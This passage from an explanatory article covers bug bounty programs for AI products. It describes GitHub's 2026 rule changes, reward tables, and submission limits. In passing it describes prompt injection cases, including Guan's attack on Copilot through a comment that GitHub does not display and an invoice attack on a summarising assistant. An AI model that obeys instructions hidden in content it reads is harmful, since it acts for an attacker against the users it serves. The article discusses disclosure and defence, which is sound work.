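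Engineers still have to repair the real flaws that a bug bounty program finds, and AI tools don't yet remove that work. In an August 2026 test by the security company 1Password, 49.3% of AI-written repairs left at least one way to carry out the attack, according to TechRadar. A program that pays for more flaws than its engineers can repair may gain little safety from the extra ones. It will also build up a list of known, unrepaired flaws that would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

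This may be why some companies have funded fixing flaws and sorting reports instead. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, GitHub, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services were among those that pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives in March 2026, ITPro reported. Google also pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to code.

### How GitHub changed its rules

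GitHub's changes affect AI products because its general bounty program also receives reports about its AI tools. In a blog post before its July 2026 overhaul, GitHub said it welcomed researchers who use AI but would require a working demonstration of harm. It would consider a report incomplete if it only described what an attack "could lead to". Small findings that led to a useful fix but didn't show significant security impact would earn GitHub merchandise instead of money.

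In the same post, GitHub treats prompt injection through content "the user chose to feed to an AI tool" as the user's responsibility rather than a flaw, because the user decided to trust that content. It takes the same view of unexpected output that a language model produces from untrusted input. If the invoicing service took this view, it could reject a report of the invoice attack because the customer had asked for a summary.

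GitHub's reasoning makes sense when someone downloads a suspicious program and runs it, but it is much weaker when the user can't see the instruction. Guan's attack on Copilot used a type of comment that GitHub doesn't display on the page, so a programmer who carefully read the post before assigning it to Copilot would have missed the attack. People also use assistants to read things they haven't read themselves. GitHub still wants reports of ways around its security controls that don't require a user to actively trust malicious content, which could cover an agent that starts automatically when a stranger comments.

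GitHub (2026) then divided its rewards between a public program and a permanent one for invited researchers. The new amounts apply to reports made from 27 July 2026:

| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to more than $30,000. Researchers need one critical, two high, four medium or seven low findings to qualify for an invitation to the VIP tier.

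GitHub also limits how many reports newcomers can send. HackerOne gives researchers a score, called signal, based on the quality of their past reports, and anyone below GitHub's threshold gets up to four initial submissions. The limit should separate careful researchers from careless ones quite well. If 40% of a careful newcomer's reports are valid and 1% of a careless one's unchecked AI output is, their chances of at least one valid report in four are about 87% and 4%. The careless newcomer could get round the limit by opening more accounts, but that takes more effort than sending another report.

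The lower payouts are harder on people who make one important discovery. A prompt injection specialist who has never reported anything to GitHub would earn $5,000 for a high-severity flaw in Copilot, compared with $20,000 for an invited researcher. Many AI researchers are new to bug bounties, so GitHub may lose some of the people best able to test its AI tools.

Google has also cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their earlier level, researchers noticed, but it still expected its total payments for 2026 to rise, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI has instead raised its security rewards. Neither approach is clearly better for finding AI flaws. Lower rewards discourage people who send weak reports for quick money, but they also make it less worthwhile to spend weeks showing that an agent can be hijacked.

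Wider reporting systems would face the same flood of reports. FLARE-AI would let a researcher alert several companies with one submission, but a careless user could also send all of them an invented flaw. Its standard fields would help triagers sort reports, although a language model can fill them in convincingly. GitHub handles the problem by judging people on their earlier reports. FLARE-AI can't fully do the same while allowing anonymous reports, and some people may be able to report a flaw only if they can stay anonymous.
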